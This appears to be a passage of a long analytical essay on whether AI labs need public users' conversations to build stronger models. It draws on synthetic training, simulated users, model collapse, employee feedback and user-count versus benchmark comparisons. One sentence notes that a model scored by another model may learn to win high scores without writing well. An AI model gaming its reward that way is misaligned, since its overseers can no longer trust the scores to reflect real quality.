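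Hiring developers to copy 223 applications at around $20,000 each would cost about $4.5 million, so automation could save labs a lot of money. But a solvable task can still be unrealistic, and an automated builder may leave out the midnight problem, as a careless contractor would.

*EnvHarness* (2026) adapts existing environments instead of building new ones. It adds a software layer that changes how an environment behaves, so that the agent can practise what it is bad at. The researchers tested this on five benchmarks in four domains, including software engineering and office work. Agents that learned in the altered environments scored up to 9.0 points higher on tasks they had not seen, and used 9.8% fewer steps. But these tasks came from the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the agents would do better in an unfamiliar job.

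A model can plan its own practice. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model learns to steer several agents across a grid with holes. After each round, it reviews its results and chooses the size of the next maps, the number of holes and how often the agents' paths conflict. A lab would otherwise need an engineer to make these choices.

### Learning from other models

When no program can check an answer, a lab can ask a model to judge it against written principles. Anthropic's 2022 version of this method is called constitutional AI. DeepSeek used a similar method to train the model that scored R1's answers to general requests. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers, with instructions to favor correct, relevant and brief ones, and to prefer a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous.

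V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also roughly matched the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the scoring model would not learn to prefer long answers. That left 66,000 pairs, produced without any user ratings.

R1's final training stage combined these scores with more checkable problems. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose by less than two points. The gains on the first two tests are partly circular, because AI models grade the answers on both and DeepSeek had prompted V3 in Arena-Hard's format. AI feedback can replace user ratings for qualities that AI judges detect, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such judges often miss the corrections users make.

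A lab can also train one model to imitate a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained several small models from other developers on R1's output, and they outperformed the versions those developers had trained to follow instructions. Distillation can spread abilities to other models with little compute, but it doesn't explain where the strongest model's abilities come from.

Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages it used for pretraining. R1 may therefore have benefited indirectly from ChatGPT's users, who presumably posted some of those answers.

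### Simulated users

Training a model to serve customers requires someone for it to talk to. Labs usually simulate a customer by giving a model a written goal and telling it to play the part. They can also train a model specifically to write like a user.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 paid participants. Simulators and people brought the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a 0–100 index of similarity to people.

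| Measure | People | Simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Agent's success rate | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Similarity index | 92.7 (between groups of people) | 76.0 at best |

Simulated customers tended to make the agent's job too easy. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer would supply a full name, email address, order number and date. Real customers complained when something went wrong, whereas simulated ones often politely tried another approach. An agent trained with these simulated customers would get little practice with vague requests or impatient people.

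More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the best general models. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The gap also appears in coding and writing tasks, where *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators and found large differences from real users. Combining two simulators with complementary habits was a first step towards narrowing the gap.

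Zhou and colleagues also found that people often disagreed with the automatic check. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases the check recorded as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it recorded as successes. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what matters to customers. They may well be right, and auditors have found faults in some of the tasks. But Kongsilp's simulated customers were satisfied with work that had failed because they could not see the database, and some participants here may have missed failures for the same reason.

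A lab could use real conversations to make simulators more realistic, then test them against other people. It could do this without a public product by paying participants, as Zhou and colleagues did. But those participants played customers whose goals the researchers had written, so they could show how people ask for a refund, but not what unexpected requests people would make.

### When errors compound

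Training on a model's own output can make later models worse, a process called model collapse. Rare cases are the clearest loss. Suppose 1% of real order sheets include times of day, and each new model learns from 100 sheets written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 includes a time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the new model never learns to write such sheets, and neither do its successors. Larger samples delay the loss, but rarer cases still disappear.

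Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Nature* in 2024, with experiments in which each generation of a model learned largely from the previous one's output. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that much of the damage comes from discarding the original data. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data at each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far:

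error after n generations, replacing the data = n × first error

error after n generations, keeping all the data ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × first error

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and at most 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow. In the paper's experiments, language models also avoided collapse when the real data stayed in the training set.

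A reliable check also helps, because it removes wrong answers before another model learns from them. For example, DeepSeek kept only R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions when it prepared training examples for R1. But a check cannot restore a kind of spreadsheet that models have stopped generating. A lab can avoid this loss by keeping its old data, so it needs new outside data mainly to learn about things that have changed.

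### Tasks without an automatic check

Many valuable tasks have no automatic check, and DeepSeek gives writing as an example. If another model scores the writing, the model in training may learn to get high scores without writing well, so DeepSeek relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The lack of an automatic check would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to writing.

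DeepSeek tested R1 before and after a stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning problems, which gives some evidence about this.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers an AI judge prefers) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
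| Arena-Hard (the same, on hard prompts) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The training helped well beyond mathematics, but mostly on questions that also have a right answer. It barely affected instruction following and had mixed effects on the two tests that an AI judge scores. These results cover only one model, from early 2025, and current models may transfer their skills better.

In November 2026, however, Kapoor and colleagues still saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by frontier agents. A research paper can't be judged on correctness alone, as a proof can, because it also needs a question worth asking and experiments that answer it. The reviewers assessed only a few early attempts, and the gap could be growing even while models improve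 at both kinds of work.

Data from inside the labs points in the same direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from how each company defines a task and a success, but it is too large to dismiss as a measurement detail.

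Even without an automatic check, a lab may not need the public to judge a model's work. It can pay experts to review research papers and accountants to review ledgers. But in Narayanan's example of a model planning a wedding, only the couple can judge whether it was the wedding they wanted.

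## Can a lab's own staff stand in for the public?

A lab can see how people react to an unreleased model by giving it to its own employees. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about four months before its release, and in that time they could correct mistakes that ordinary customers had no chance to see.

Suppose the March spreadsheet belongs to an accountant at the lab. The accountant can send an engineer the file, point out that the dates include a hidden time of day, and explain which formula would have been right. Engineers often learn much less from a customer. In the postmortem that Willison quotes, written after Claude's faults in August 2025, Anthropic explained that its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback.

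Employees also do software engineering and AI research, the work that labs most want to automate. Few members of the public train frontier models, and a lab can't easily hire contractors to do this work without showing them its secrets.

### How Anthropic's staff use Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that staff used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures at 28% and 20% for a year earlier.

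| Claude Code sessions at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the employee | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Employees brought harder tasks but wrote a third fewer messages per session, so each session gave Anthropic fewer corrections to learn from. But those corrections can be very expert. One security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

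Staff also kept some of the hardest work for themselves, including high-level design. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. One reason was that Claude lacked their knowledge of their team's code. When an engineer does such a task without Claude, the lab gets no record of how Claude would have failed.

The productivity figures are employees' own estimates. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name, so employees may hesitate to tell their employer that its product doesn't help them.

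By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The median estimate among 130 staff was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, but Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code of unchanged quality would mean researchers' output had more than doubled, though some colleagues disagree.

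These gains come from having the model do work and are separate from the benefits of feedback. But a lab can get both without releasing anything.

### OpenAI's staff as a preview of the public

The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work, up from about 40% in August 2025. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared these employees with customers in June 2026. The "skills" in the table are reusable instructions for a particular kind of task.

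| Measure | OpenAI staff | Business customers | Individual users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex's share of text generated by Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. The heaviest 1% ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, warn that its staff are not representative, because they face no limits on their Codex use, know the models well and share tips.

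A lab can learn from its own staff when they use a product in new ways before customers do. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's staff used Codex much as business customers did in mid-2026. If customers keep following staff in this way, the lab can find out from its staff what will go wrong when a customer runs five agents at once, months before many customers try it.

OpenAI's staff also includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. The legal and recruiting departments hardly used Codex in January 2026, but OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that it had become their main AI tool by around April. A lab can therefore observe a fair range of office work among its own staff, although its lawyers work on an AI company's legal problems.

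### Claude Code began as an internal tool

Anthropic found one of its most important products by watching its own staff. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that there was no master plan. Cherny was trying out odd uses of Claude, such as having it comment on whatever music was playing, and then gave it access to the terminal, where programmers type commands. Cherny soon found the tool useful enough to use every day. The core team got access next, then all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers.

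Foxxe Labs' *The Accidental Revolution*, a second-hand account, reports that Anthropic released Claude Code internally in November 2024 and that half the engineers were using it by the fifth day. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use it. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025.

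Anthropic therefore didn't need public usage data to learn that programmers wanted an agent in their terminal. Most new features also began with staff building what they wished the product had. But the public influenced later development. Product manager Cat Wu told Latent Space that users had often asked for Claude Code to read web pages. After noticing how much users trusted Claude Code, the team also let it edit files without asking each time.

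Foxxe Labs reports that some people at Anthropic wanted to keep the tool internal because it gave the company an engineering advantage. Others argued that Anthropic would learn more about safety and capability from real users, and they won.

### Do labs train on their employees' work?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly whether it trains models on its employees' sessions. Both do test models on their own work. The State of AI describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A task like this could also be used for reinforcement learning, since a computer can time the result, but the scores don't show that Anthropic used it that way.

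In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train its models, according to a Reuters report cited by The Next Web. A spokesperson told LeadDev that agents need real examples of how people use computers (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). Meta has billions of users, but a chat with its assistant doesn't show how someone works through a menu.

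Many employees objected, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition. Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In June, Meta paused the programme after sensitive data became visible to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended in September. A lab has more power over its employees than over its customers, but in practice it may still need the employees' consent.

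### What three months of staff feedback gave NVIDIA

The chip company NVIDIA has published a rare count of how much usable feedback employees provide. Its internal assistant, NVInfo, answers questions about things like benefits, company policies and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVInfo serves more than 30,000 employees, but only about 800 used it each week, asking about 2,000 questions.

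Over three months, that makes roughly 26,000 questions. Employees rated 1,224 answers, of which 495 got a thumbs-down. The researchers looked for two kinds of error among these:

- **Sending a question to the wrong part of the system.** An AI judge flagged 140 cases, but only 32 were real errors. In one, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the part that knows public holidays instead of the part that knows company policy.
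- **Rewording a question wrongly before searching.** The researchers read 250 of the 495 cases, found ten such errors and chose four as examples. In one, the assistant took "RESS" to mean "Resource" when it stands for "Real Estate & Site Services".

Three months of use by a large company produced 36 corrections that went into training, about one for every 700 questions. More than 90% of the thumbs-downs had other causes, which the project did not address.

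NVIDIA made good use of the few corrections it had. It added the 32 routing errors to 729 other examples and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to route each question. The small model was right 96% of the time, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. For rewording, NVIDIA used a larger model to turn the four examples into 5,000 synthetic ones. Another small model, trained on most of these, scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the large one.

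The assistant became faster and cheaper, but its routing became no more accurate. The gain in rewording was about 19 of 500 test questions, all of them synthetic and based on the same four examples. The researchers also couldn't log everything, because company policy restricted storing full questions and answers. A frontier lab would probably get far more from its staff, who use its models for hours a day and have a stake in improving them. But NVIDIA's experience shows that having 30,000 employees doesn't guarantee much feedback.

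### A rough comparison of volume

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The table compares these users with a lab of 5,000 employees who each run agents for 2.5 hours a day, the median at OpenAI. The 40% is the earlier estimate of the share of sessions left after excluding those ruled out by contracts, refusals or privacy law. The other numbers are guesses.

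| | Staff | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Hours of agent work per person per day | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Total hours per day | 12,500 | 1,250,000 |
| Share the lab may train on | 100% | 40% |
| Share hard enough to challenge the model | 20% | 2% |
| Share in which someone reliably explains what went wrong | 25% | 5% |
| Useful hours per day | 625 | 500 |

On these assumptions, the public does 100 times as much work with the model as the staff but supplies a slightly smaller amount of useful feedback. The result depends heavily on how much of the public's work is hard. If 10% of it were hard, the public would supply 2,500 useful hours, four times as many as the staff.

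Some evidence suggests the share is higher. Johnston and colleagues examined a sample of individual Codex users who allow training on their data. In May 2026, 25.6% of them made at least one request that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. But a task that takes a person a long time may be easy for a model, and one such request a month could be a small part of someone's use.

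Getting explanations from staff also takes more of a lab's working time than getting them from the public. If 5,000 employees each spend ten minutes a day on explanations, that adds up to more than 800 hours, or the working day of about 100 people. Some of that time would otherwise go to research.

### What staff would miss

Staff do much worse at finding rare failures. If each of the 5,000 employees has 20 conversations a day (another guess), a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about once every ten days, compared with about 300 times a day in a product as widely used as ChatGPT. This comparison also assumes that employees use the model as the public does, but few people would ask their employer's chatbot about subjects such as marital problems on a work account.

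Employees are also unusually good at asking for what they want. Like the simulated customers who gave their full name and order number at once, they may make a model look more dependable than it is. A lab's staff probably includes no court clerks or farmers and does most of its work in a few languages. Employees don't normally try to trick the model into helping with a crime, or come to believe that it understands them better than any person has.

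Even in programming, Anthropic's staff missed faults that customers noticed. Before releasing an instruction for Claude to write shorter answers, Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no sign that it would make Claude's code worse.

No lab has published a comparison of models trained on staff feedback and on public feedback, so the judgements below are mostly inference.

| Capability | Could staff replace the public? | Basis |
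| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Yes, and they are probably better | Inference: staff do this work daily and few outsiders can |
| Large software projects | Mostly | Inference from heavy internal use; customers' code is more varied |
| Finding new uses for experts | Often | Claude Code, though this is one case |
| General office work | Partly | Inference from the range of jobs at OpenAI |
| Other occupations and languages | No | Inference; a lab could hire experts instead |
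| Avoiding rare failures | No | The arithmetic above |
| Advising vulnerable people | No | The GPT-4o episode; clinicians could help once the lab knows of the problem |

It is less certain that staff can stand in for the public in software than in AI research, because a lab's engineers all work on much the same code. A model that learned only from them might pick up one company's habits and do worse on a bank's thirty-year-old payment system. The lab could reduce this risk without a public release by adding public repositories to the training data and paying outside programmers.

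## Do the developers with the most users have the strongest models?

OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, yet in November 2026 the two companies' best models were about equally capable. If users' conversations and ratings were a major source of capability, the developers with the most users would usually have the strongest models. Comparing developers is a rough test, because they also differ in money, staff, computing power and the kind of people who use their products.

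### Users and scores in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale on which Epoch AI combines models' results from many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, and a model's expected result on it is

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (model's ECI − difficulty)))

A program finds the values that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so a gap of seven points represents about six months of progress.

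The mid-2026 scores and the estimates of training compute in the table come from Epoch AI. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model listed. Most user counts are the companies' own, but the Chinese research firm QuestMobile counted the users of DeepSeek and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot.

| Developer | Users | ECI, mid-2026 | Latest ECI | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
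| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 161.3 | About 174 | GPT-5: 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Google | 1 billion monthly, Gemini app (October 2026) | 155.1 | 166 | – |
| Meta | 1 billion monthly, Meta AI (May 2025) | 154.6 | – | – |
| ByteDance | 172 million monthly, Doubao (September 2025) | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 145 million monthly (September 2025) | 149.7 | – | V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Alibaba | 100 million monthly, Qwen app (January 2026) | 153.2 | – | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
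| xAI | 600 million monthly for X and Grok together (January 2026) | 148.9 | – | Grok 4: 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic | No published total | 161.0 | 174 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

Several of these user counts are more than a year old, and they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI counts weekly users, whereas Meta counts monthly users of its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook. Epoch marks its compute estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.

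The latest scores are more certain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. In October, a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave similar results, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50 and DeepSeek's best model at 32.

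Both indexes measure performance on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If user data mainly makes models more dependable in everyday work, the ECI could miss much of the benefit.

### A correlation that depends on one company

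Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n developers, with d the difference between a developer's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rankings below use the mid-2026 scores and involve some guesswork. ByteDance's rank is based on its Arena rating, which The Next Web (2026) reports was 1,464 in March, the highest of any Chinese model and 39 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Grok and Claude rank last by users because each seems to have had fewer users than the Chinese chatbots.

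| Developer | Rank by users | Rank by score | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 2 | 36 |

The last column adds up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/504 = 0.48. With eight developers, ρ would have to reach about 0.74 for chance alone to produce a correlation that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

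Anthropic accounts for 36 of the 44 points in the sum of squared rank differences. Without Anthropic, the rank correlation (ρ) rises to 0.96, and a reader might conclude that user numbers explain nearly all of the differences in model strength. If Claude has more users than assumed and belongs in fourth place by users, ρ is 0.90. If Anthropic and OpenAI swap the top two places in the ranking by model strength, where only 0.3 points separated them in mid-2026, ρ falls to 0.31. Counting everyone on X as a Grok user would give 0.33.

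Even a perfect correlation between user numbers and model strength would not show that users made the models strong. People may choose a chatbot because it is good, and a rich company can afford both a better model and more advertising. It is more informative to look at how individual developers' models changed when their audiences or access to data changed.

Computing power is the most obvious rival explanation throughout. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. But compute doesn't explain everything either. Epoch estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored three points lower.

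### Anthropic caught up under its old terms

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. It had already caught up with OpenAI once under those terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has an ECI of 130, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 129. OpenAI then pulled ahead with its first reasoning models.

| Date | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's lead |
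| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1: 144.3 | GPT-5: 150.0 | −5.7 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5: 149.6 | GPT-5 Pro: 150.5 | −0.9 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6: 155.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex: 155.9 | −0.3 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5: 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.3 | −0.3 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 174 | GPT-6 Astra: 169 | +5 |

Anthropic closed most of the gap with OpenAI by the end of November 2025, less than seven weeks after the deadline for users to choose whether to share their chats. The newly shared chats had hardly any time to affect Anthropic's Opus 4.5, especially if models take as long to develop as Anthropic says. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored 153.4, which put Opus 4.5 nearly four points, or about three months, behind the frontier. A lab can evidently get within about three months of the frontier without training on most of its users' chats.

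The later rows are harder to interpret. Anthropic took the lead only after it had been able to train on far more conversations for a year. During that year, its revenue and supply of processors also grew enormously, and its staff were using Claude to speed up their research. Any of these could explain the last few points.

Anthropic also always had some feedback. Some users had opted in to training on their sessions, its engineers used Claude all day, and business customers could describe what went wrong even though their sessions stayed out of training. Many of its users are programmers, who bring long tasks and can test the result. A lab may learn more from a thousand such users than from a million who make short, simple requests. Anthropic's case is therefore stronger evidence against the importance of a mass audience than against the importance of users in general.

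Most of Anthropic's revenue has come from businesses, whose data it promises not to train on by default. Its income has therefore grown much faster than the data available for training, which makes it an unusually good case for separating the effects of the two. That isn't possible with OpenAI, because its income and data have grown together.

### DeepSeek's audience came after R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. R1 briefly matched the best American model that February, according to The Next Web's summary of Stanford's AI Index. DeepSeek had trained R1 mostly on problems with checkable answers, so the model's strength attracted users rather than resulting from them.

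DeepSeek fell further behind its competitors after it gained a large audience. If a large audience were a strong advantage, it should have gained on them. The version of R1 from May 2025 scored about five points less than OpenAI's o3, according to Epoch AI. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and in April 2026 V4-Pro was nearly 12 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which had come out the day before. At 14 points of progress a year, the gap grew from about four months to ten.

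A shortage of computing power could easily have hidden any benefit DeepSeek got from its users. It trained V4-Pro with roughly a seventh of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, which was released the previous summer, and American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek may also have made little use of its users' conversations, since it describes its training on them as minimal. Because it publishes its models' weights, many companies run the models on their own servers, and DeepSeek doesn't receive those conversations.

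Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese developers removes part of this difficulty, because they all face similar restrictions on chips. Moonshot and Z.ai have much smaller chatbot audiences than DeepSeek, but in mid-2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4, both slightly above DeepSeek's 149.7. Epoch's margins of error for the three overlap, so the scores don't prove that Z.ai and Moonshot were ahead, but DeepSeek had no visible lead despite its larger audience.

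ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users, but its models have not overtaken the leading American ones. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### Meta improved without a new audience

Meta's apps had more than three billion daily users when the company released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its assistant reached a billion monthly users the following month. No developer could offer people a chatbot more easily. Yet Llama 4 disappointed many people who tried it, and the version that was popular on Arena was not the one Meta released.

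A year later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, about three points, or roughly three months, behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Meta had billions of users before and after, so the size of its audience can't explain the improvement.

Its staff and spending had changed much more. In 2025 Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory, and used very large pay packages to recruit researchers from its competitors. It also planned to raise its capital spending from about $72 billion in 2025 to at least $115 billion in 2026, though some of that money supports advertising and its other products.

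Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the next model, released in October, as a frontier model and "the next step on our scaling ladder". The phrase suggests larger training runs, and Meta doesn't credit its users in that passage. Muse Wonder Full had the best result on one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests, which involves reading PDF documents, but overall it ranked below at least six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

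Meta's users may still have helped. Meta began training on Europeans' chats with its assistant in 2025, and a new team might have made much better use of data that the old one had neglected. People who talk to an assistant inside WhatsApp rarely bring work that would challenge a strong model. Meta's history mainly shows that a huge audience isn't enough to produce a strong model, and that a company's models can improve very quickly while its audience stays the same.

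### Google gained users and strength together

Google is the best case for the opposite view. Its Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to one billion a year later. Over roughly the same period, its best ECI score rose from 146, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 166, for Gemini 4 Argon. This is what one would expect if user data improved the models and stronger models attracted more users.

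But every leading developer's score rose that year, including those with few users, so Google's position relative to its competitors is a better test. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it was about three points ahead of OpenAI's best model. By June 2026 Google was six points behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon, three points behind GPT-6 Astra, was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Google added hundreds of millions of users but ended the year in a weaker position than when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

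Some of those users came for reasons other than Gemini's general ability. The Nano Banana image model attracted many in autumn 2025, and Google can offer Gemini to anyone with an Android phone or Gmail account. Google also designs its own AI chips, which gives it plenty of computing power whether or not the app is popular.

OpenAI's record fits a self-reinforcing loop even less well. It has had the largest chatbot audience since the end of 2022, so its leads should have grown longer if such a loop were at work. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's later model o1, lasted little more than three months. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, so the model with the longest lead did most of its learning before OpenAI had a mass audience. OpenAI did use lessons from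 ChatGPT when it refined GPT-4's behaviour.

User data could still be useful even though leads have shortened. Several labs may now have as much of it as they can use, in which case it would help all of them and give none an advantage.

### Why the hundredth million adds so little

The economics of data make that possibility quite plausible. Suppose a lab wants to know what share of tasks a new model completes to users' satisfaction. If the true share is p and the lab looks at n random tasks, its estimate will typically be off by

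√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 60%, the error shrinks like this:

| Tasks examined | Typical error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.49 |
| 1 million | 0.049 |
| 100 million | 0.0049 |

A hundred times as many tasks make the estimate ten times as precise. Going from 10,000 tasks to a million lets the lab detect an improvement of a fifth of a point, which is useful, but going on to 100 million adds almost nothing of value because no sensible decision depends on a few thousandths of a point.

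Training a model, like estimating a percentage, has diminishing returns. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that one part of a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the 0.28th power of the amount of training text. A hundredfold increase in text would leave about 28% of that part. The rest of the error depends on the size of the model or can't be removed at all. Their estimate covers general text, and user conversations that repeat the same few requests would probably stop improving the model sooner.

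Rare failures are the exception, because the number a lab sees is proportional to its traffic. At 300 million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in a billion conversations appears every three or four days. A lab with a hundredth of that traffic would wait about 11 months to see it, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users, in which one customer's data improves the product for everybody, from learning within a user, in which the product adapts to the person who supplied the data. A count of users doesn't capture this distinction. An accountant's complaint about the missing orders of 31 March can teach a model something that helps every accountant, but learning that the same accountant likes one-sentence explanations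 helps only that accountant.

Learning across users favours the company with more customers, but only while extra data still improves the product. In an earlier article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright contrasted smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn what a household likes, with driver-assistance systems, which keep encountering new dangerous situations. Learning within a user makes it harder for that user to leave, because a new supplier would have to start again, but it doesn't improve the product for new customers.

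A lab with a hundred times as many users as its competitor doesn't know any one of them better. Any benefit of the extra users to frontier capability has to come from learning across users, and that learning has steeply diminishing returns for common requests.

### What search engines gained from more queries

People asked the same question about search engines 20 years earlier. When someone searches, the engine records which result they click and whether they come back to try another. It can then rank the useful pages higher for the next person who types the same words.

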